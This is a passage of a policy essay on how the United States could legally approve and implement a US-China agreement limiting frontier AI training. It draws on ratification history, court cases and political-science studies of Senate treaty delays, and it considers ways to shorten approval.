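Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. AI would be a harder case for the government, because thousands of researchers already know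 the methods and most of their work has nothing to do with weapons. The government could also cite a 2010 decision upholding a ban on giving training and advice to foreign terrorist groups, but that law did not stop people from speaking independently.

Computer code falls between speech and conduct. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do. The argument for protection is weaker for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because people cannot read them as they read code. A ban on releasing weights might therefore survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat a ban on publishing the training method.

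Congress could avoid much of this dispute by limiting federal funding, large experiments and the transfer of technology abroad, but not publication. Allowing publication would make the agreement less effective, because a published improvement could help someone train a more capable model below the limit.

### Letting an international body change the limit

The training limits would need regular revision as methods improved. But if the head of the technical body could lower a limit for 30 days, a company might break American law by doing something that was legal the day before, even though no American official had approved the change.

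A federal appeals court considered a similar problem in 2006. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the treaty's members agreed on limits for the pesticide methyl bromide. An environmental group asked the court to enforce those limits against the Environmental Protection Agency. The court refused, ruling that they were political commitments and not American law. It warned that giving such decisions automatic legal force would raise serious constitutional questions, since neither Congress nor the president would have approved each one.

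Congress could solve most of this problem by letting a federal agency adopt the Council's decisions as regulations. The agency would need criteria from Congress, and companies could challenge its rules in court. For emergencies, Congress could authorise an American official to impose a temporary limit the same day the international body does, because waiting even a few weeks for public comment would defeat the purpose of a 30-day change.

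Amendments are more troublesome because the Council can amend the draft by agreement between its members, so a president's representative could accept a new obligation that the Senate had never seen. Senators would probably make their consent conditional on seeing any important amendment first, as they did with material changes to New START.

### Is an AI model an "armament"?

The statute under which Congress approved SALT I applies to limits on American "Armed Forces or armaments". If that statute covers the draft, the president would need a treaty or new legislation, and could not base the agreement on the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers. Senators could also repeat their demand that important arms limits be made by treaty.

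If AI models are not armaments, the president could use existing laws for the parts of the agreement they cover, and Congress could approve the rest as ordinary regulation of commerce. Supporters would need a statute to bind companies either way, so the classification would mainly affect whether senators could plausibly insist on 67 votes as well.

Commercial models are not weapons in the usual sense, and most of their users are civilians. But until 1996 the government controlled encryption software as a "defense article", on the same list as bombs and tanks. The draft also limits training by the armed forces, subjects some military data centres to monitoring, and cites arms control treaties as precedents.

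The military provisions probably make this draft a limit on armaments. Negotiators could separate them from a commercial limit, and Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of their text. But a commercial limit alone would let either government train a banned model in a military laboratory, so China and the Senate might both refuse one part without the other.

### How approval grows with content

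The draft's appendix describes a gradual path, beginning with a joint declaration and limited information sharing. The next steps would be secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The full restrictions would follow only after the two countries had tested their verification methods.

| Agreement | What it needs from American companies | Likely approval |
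|---|---|---|
| Notification of AI incidents | Nothing, if governments share what they already know | No vote |
| Shared testing standards | Voluntary cooperation | No vote; a law if testing becomes compulsory |
| Advance notice of training runs | Reports, some of which officials pass to China | Probably a law |
| Audits, with power to pause training | Access to models and obedience to orders | A law, and perhaps a treaty vote |
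| The full MIRI draft | Limits on training, chips and research | Several laws, yearly funding and probably a treaty vote |

Under an incident notification agreement, officials could report only what they knew. The same agreement would be much more useful if Congress required companies to tell the government about serious incidents.

Advance notice of a training run looks almost as modest, but it could reveal a company's strategy, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. Officials might avoid this problem by reporting only that an unnamed company plans a run above a certain size.

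The domestic legal burden rises sharply once an agreement lets someone stop a company's AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less sweeping treaty than MIRI's, under which developers could exceed a computing threshold if they accepted strict oversight. Government safety institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. This would avoid a flat ban, but the United States would still need a law to make companies obey an order to pause.

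### Asking for a "treaty" or an "agreement"

Advocates of limits on AI disagree about what to call their proposals. MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but called its November 2025 version an agreement.

Some advocates prefer "agreement" because they think national security specialists assume that anyone who says "treaty" does not know how hard it is to win a two-thirds Senate vote. "Agreement" can also include approval by ordinary law and smaller first steps. Others prefer "treaty" because it suggests a serious commitment that is hard to abandon, and because they would rather ask openly for what they think is necessary than for what seems politically possible. They also worry that "agreement" suggests a president could do it alone. Even people within MIRI have disagreed about which word to use.

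The later draft might be easier to approve because its governing body changed, though the change of name did not help. The earlier treaty version lets a council of 15 countries change technical limits by majority vote, so other countries could outvote the United States. The later version gives the United States a veto. However, the earlier version protects the Senate slightly better on amendments. MIRI's *Article XIV* requires every country to accept an amendment, or at least not to reject it within 90 days, which would give senators time to object before a president let the deadline pass.

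Those who want to call the draft a "treaty" overestimate how much the word would protect a commitment, since presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties on their own authority. Those who prefer "agreement" are right that Congress could approve the draft in another form, but they would need to explain that this still means passing a law. In 2015, critics of the Iran deal complained that Barack Obama had avoided a treaty vote, and calling an AI limit an "agreement" would not prevent the same complaint.

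## How long approval takes, and what could shorten it

The Senate approved the 1963 test ban 50 days after it was signed, but took 1,562 days to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table compares the American cases and adds the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The numbers in brackets are days since signing.

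| Agreement | Route | Signed | Sent to Congress | Approved | Vote | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Treaty | 5 Aug 1963 | 8 Aug 1963 (3) | 24 Sep 1963 (50) | 80–19 | 10 Oct 1963 (66) |
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 13 Jun 1972 (18) | 3 Aug 1972 (69) | 88–2 | 3 Oct 1972 (130) |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Ordinary law | 26 May 1972 | 13 Jun 1972 (18) | 30 Sep 1972 (127) | Senate 88–2, House 308–4 | 3 Oct 1972 (130) |
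| SALT II | Treaty | 18 Jun 1979 | 22 Jun 1979 (4) | Never | None | Never |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 25 Jan 1988 (48) | 27 May 1988 (171) | 93–5 | 1 Jun 1988 (176) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty | 13 Jan 1993 | 23 Nov 1993 (314) | 24 Apr 1997 (1,562) | 74–26 | 29 Apr 1997 (1,567) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Treaty | 24 Sep 1996 | 22 Sep 1997 (363) | Rejected 13 Oct 1999 (1,114) | 48–51 | Never |
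| Moscow Treaty | Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 20 Jun 2002 (27) | 6 Mar 2003 (286) | Unanimous | 1 Jun 2003 (373) |
| New START | Treaty | 8 Apr 2010 | 13 May 2010 (35) | 22 Dec 2010 (258) | 71–26 | 5 Feb 2011 (303) |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Concluded 14 Jul 2015 | 19 Jul 2015 (5) | Review ended 17 Sep 2015 (65) | Opponents got 58 of the 60 votes they needed | Sanctions relief from 16 Jan 2016 (186) |
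| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 22 Apr 2016 | Not sent | Accepted 3 Sep 2016 (134) | None | 4 Nov 2016 (196) |
| Islamabad memorandum | Political commitment | 17 Jun 2026 | 18 Jun 2026 (1) | None sought | None | At once |

Opposition alone does not explain the delays. No senator voted against the Moscow Treaty, yet the Senate took four weeks longer to approve it than to approve New START, which 26 senators opposed. The Senate did not vote on a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests until 1990, when it approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to the list of votes in Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium* (2018).

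A dozen chosen cases cannot give a probability that an AI agreement would win approval, or a reliable forecast of how long approval would take. Most are well known because they were important or bitterly disputed. Averaging the approval times would also leave out SALT II and the comprehensive test ban, which never won approval.

### The INF Treaty and the Moscow summit

The Senate examined the INF Treaty closely and still approved it in under six months. In a message published by the Reagan Library (1988), Ronald Reagan told senators that officials had testified at more than 70 hearings, answered over 1,300 written questions and provided 31 volumes of negotiating records. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 17 to 2 at the end of March (Los Angeles Times, *INF Treaty Goes to Senate on 17-2 Committee Vote*).

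This review found flaws the administration had missed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Two other committees raised questions about the text, and the final debate started several days late so that Secretary of State George Shultz could settle them with his Soviet counterpart in Geneva. Senators then rejected every attempt to amend the treaty itself.

The Foreign Service Journal (2012) reports that supporters of the INF Treaty feared election politics would push the Senate vote into 1989. A Moscow summit at the end of May 1988 gave the Senate a deadline, and it voted two days before Reagan arrived. Missing that deadline would have been embarrassing but, unlike missing the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention, would have caused no legal harm. Trump and Xi could also use one of their summits to set a deadline.

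Democrats controlled the Senate in 1988, as they will from January 2027. They pushed Republican President Ronald Reagan's treaty through while some conservative Republicans tried to prolong the debate. In return, the Democrats won a condition that barred a president from changing the interpretation the Senate had accepted. Reagan objected that the Senate could not reduce his constitutional powers this way, but he ratified the treaty.

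### Which treaties take longest

The main statistical study is Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015). They examined 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent, using statistical models covering 1967 to 2008. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a treaty to the Senate, which then took another two years. About a quarter of the treaties never completed the process. The study used a survival model, which estimates how long an event takes to happen and includes cases in which it hasn't happened yet.

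Kelley and Pevehouse argue that treaties compete with domestic laws for the Senate's time. Even when more than two thirds of senators support a treaty, a few opponents can make the debate so long that leaders prefer to spend the time on something voters will notice. The results fit this explanation:

- Senate approval took about 40 percent longer when a treaty needed implementing legislation.
- It was also about 40 percent slower outside presidential election years, when there is more chance of passing domestic laws.
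- Presidents took longer to submit treaties when their own party held more seats in Congress, presumably because they had better prospects of passing other bills.
- A markedly more conservative chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee lengthened approval by nearly 40 percent.

The percentages are safer to use than the study's conversions into years, because Kelley and Pevehouse equate the first two effects with about six extra years but say that a conservative chairman, whose percentage effect is almost identical, adds only two.

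In a 2009 study, Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake had also found that a conservative chairman delays treaties and that a president with more allies in Congress waits longer for ratification, though they could not explain the second result. Kelley and Pevehouse separated the president's decision to submit a treaty from the Senate's decision to approve it, and traced most of that delay to the White House. Presidents may also avoid the Senate altogether by making executive agreements instead. In *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012) found that during his first three years Obama made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less.

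An AI agreement would need implementing legislation, so approval would probably take a long time. But the study found that this requirement caused less delay when the president had fewer allies in Congress, and Trump's party will be in the minority in the Senate from January 2027. The calendar makes 2028 a better year than 2027 for quick approval. Arms control treaties did not take significantly longer to approve than environmental ones.

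A treaty between only the United States and China would fall outside the study, which excluded bilateral treaties because most are routine agreements on subjects such as tax and extradition. A treaty limiting AI would also attract far more attention than most of the 352 treaties, so competition for floor time might matter less than open opposition. A former Foreign Relations Committee insider, writing in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, doubts that such patterns predict much. The insider says that an agreement's treatment depends on which politicians feel responsible for it, who campaigns for it and whether senators might lose votes over it, and that these factors can be unpredictable.

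### Why hawks win approval more cheaply

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz tried to explain why Republican presidents have usually won approval for arms treaties with fewer concessions than Democratic presidents. They built a mathematical model and compared it with two pairs of agreements: SALT I with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START. In each pair, a Republican signed the first and a Democrat the second.

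The model gives each politician a score, U, for spending a share m of the country's resources on its armed forces:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here f is the share the rival country spends. The first part of the formula is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of international influence, multiplied by g, the importance the politician attaches to it. Hawks have a higher g than doves. The score is highest when m equals √(g × f) − f. If both countries spend 25 percent, a president with a g of 1 would want to stay at that level, while one with a g of 0.64 would want to cut to 15 percent even if the rival cut nothing.

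This gives a dovish president a credibility problem. Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply. If a hawkish president signs a treaty, senators can infer that it is probably safe, because a hawk would not otherwise accept the cuts. A dove might sign a bad treaty too, so senators look to a well-informed and more hawkish colleague, who can ask for extra military spending in return for an endorsement. The endorsement is still informative even though the president made concessions to get it, because the colleague would demand more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

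During the SALT II debate, Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat and defence specialist, asked Jimmy Carter to increase military spending by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had planned 3 percent, and on 12 December 1979 he announced about 4. Kreps and colleagues believe approval was within reach until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later that month. They cite another scholar's view that the Senate would have approved the treaty had it voted in the second half of August. Both claims are hard to test. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty in November, but only narrowly, and the Armed Services Committee's critical report in December suggests Carter was already struggling to win approval before the invasion.

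Four agreements are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effect of the deal's content. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections, so senators had less to object to, and its approval took fewer concessions than New START's but was no faster.

*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) reviews research, including public opinion experiments, which finds that cooperation with a rival wins more support at home when a hawk proposes it. It is unclear how much this matters in the Senate, since the public may know little about a treaty before the vote. In a December 2010 survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, weeks before the Senate voted on it.

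Goldfien argues that the most promising pair of leaders is a hawk who must face voters and a dove who doesn't. The hawk can reassure the public, while the dove can offer concessions without fearing an election loss. He tests this on Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. He chose two successes with the same pairing, so the cases can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it works.

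Trump's talk of winning a race with China would help reassure hawks about an AI agreement, but he would need at least 23 Democratic votes for a treaty. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves like a more hawkish senator and demands more in return for a vote. Democrats might ask for domestic AI rules instead of weapons. In China, Xi's willingness to compromise would matter more than his reputation with the public.

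### Nine months of AI progress

The Senate took about nine months to approve the Moscow Treaty and eight and a half to approve New START. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap held, Chinese developers would match the American models available at signing in about seven months, two months before a nine-month approval ended, and senators would be judging an outdated balance between the two countries.

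Companies could also start building a data centre after the signing and complete a large training run before a cap applied. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, although the quickest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale centre is a year.

A fixed cap would also weaken during the wait as algorithms and data improved. Suppose two presidents sign a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the top threshold in MIRI's draft, and methods become three times as efficient each year. Nine months later, a training run at the cap could match one that needed about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations on signing day. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the equivalent would be 3.8 × 10²⁴, and negotiators would have to lower the cap to 2.6 × 10²³ to preserve its effect. With a delay as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, even the slower rate would weaken the cap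 more than a hundredfold.

Negotiators could include a cap that falls automatically from the day of signing. They would have to guess the rate of progress, but a fixed cap also relies on a guess that progress will be too slow to matter.

### Ways to save time

**A guaranteed vote.** Congress could promise in advance to vote on an agreement by a set date, as it did for trade. Under the "fast track" procedure created in 1974, which Hathaway describes, committees had 45 days to report a trade bill, and each chamber had to vote within 15 days after that. Members could not amend or filibuster the bill, and debate lasted at most 20 hours in each chamber. The process could take up to 60 days, or 90 if the bill affected revenue and the House had to go first, not counting days when a chamber was out of session.

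The United States concluded 16 free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, and Congress approved all but one under this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). The authority lapsed in July 2021. For AI, Congress would first have to pass a law setting up the procedure, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. The agreement itself would then need only a simple majority in each chamber. The main weakness is that either chamber can change its own rules, as the House did in 2008 when it suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia. Congress did not approve that agreement until 2011.

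The two governments could provisionally apply parts of an agreement while their legislatures considered it. The United States and other countries applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced the arrangement in the 1990s. This was possible partly because they had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. An AI agreement would face the same limit, so a president could start sharing information at once but would still need a law to stop companies from training models. Senators might also feel that the president was bypassing them. Either government could end the arrangement by announcing that it did not intend to join.

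**A framework with adjustable annexes.** Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. An AI agreement could put its computing thresholds in an annex that officials update the same way. The Senate would have to accept this method when it consented to the agreement, and Congress would have to let an American agency turn each new threshold into law. However, governments might approve an easy framework and never agree on the difficult part. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention within months, but Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol that followed it.

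Finke recommends a variation in which the limit lasts for a fixed period and a new organisation uses that time to decide when AI development could safely resume. Negotiators would not have to agree on the conditions for resuming before they signed, but senators would be consenting to a limit without knowing what would end it.

**Matching national laws.** Each country could pass its own limit, to take effect only when the other's did. Congress did something similar for computer chip designs in 1984, when it offered legal protection to foreign companies whose governments were moving towards equivalent laws. Japan passed such a law the following year. Each country would need only ordinary legislation, but neither would owe the other anything under international law or gain the right to inspect the other's data centres.

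The presidents could first announce a pause as a political commitment, then negotiate a treaty while it lasted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, during talks on a ban, and no legislature had to approve the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, two years before the test ban treaty. If one country suddenly ended an AI pause, the country that had kept its promise could fall behind. The American president would also depend on American companies to pause voluntarily.

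**Senators as observers.** If senators observe the talks, negotiators can learn their objections before finishing the text. The Senate created an Arms Control Observer Group in 1985, and its members followed the INF talks. *Delayed Ratification* (2011), a study of investment treaties, found that countries ratified faster when their governments were better able to foresee the obstacles. The two-thirds vote would still be necessary, and Kreps and colleagues point out that a senator consulted during the talks can ask for more after the signing. Carter's administration accepted General Edward Rowny, an ally of Senator Henry Jackson, on the SALT II delegation. Rowny resigned just before the summit where Carter signed the treaty, and Jackson opposed it.

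A guaranteed vote would probably save more time than any other route to a binding agreement, because it would address the two causes of delay that have no deadline, committee review and the scheduling of a floor vote. It would work best alongside a promise of restraint like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972, so that companies could not use the weeks before approval to race ahead.

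### The case for taking longer

Some delay is useful. Hathaway argues that Congress's approval of a finished agreement makes the commitment more reliable and gives presidents a reason to involve legislators from the start. The INF review also found mistakes before they could cause disputes with the Soviet Union. An AI agreement would be newer and more technical, so its first draft would probably contain more mistakes. Nyarko found that treaties have also lasted longer than executive agreements, though the Senate's vote may not be the reason.

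But the benefits come from the work senators do, which takes up only part of the wait. The Senate approved the INF Treaty in four months, while the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and New START spent much of their time there waiting for hearings or a vote. A deadline of about four months would allow a review as thorough as the INF Treaty's. The 60 days allowed for trade bills might be too short for a first agreement on AI, particularly if Congress had to write a licensing law at the same time.

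### Would a crisis remove the delay?

Some people expect a serious AI accident to make these calculations irrelevant. Congress can act quickly in an emergency. The Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, 32 days after its signature. In 2001 Congress authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks. The quick approval of the 1963 test ban also came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

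The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring countries to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. The United States signed it on the first day but did not ratify it until September 1988, although the convention required very little of American companies.

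A crisis would also leave the hardest parts of an AI agreement unresolved. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal to design AI agents that refuse to break treaties, warns that even negotiations begun after an AI crisis would face disputes over intrusive monitoring and legal loopholes. Officials would still need time to draft the agreement and install monitoring equipment, unless they had prepared both beforehand.

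The type of crisis matters too. An accident that frightened both countries equally could persuade senators who had opposed a limit to support one. But if Americans blamed China, many senators would refuse to trust it to keep any agreement, and the president might have to ask the Senate for a delay, as Carter did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
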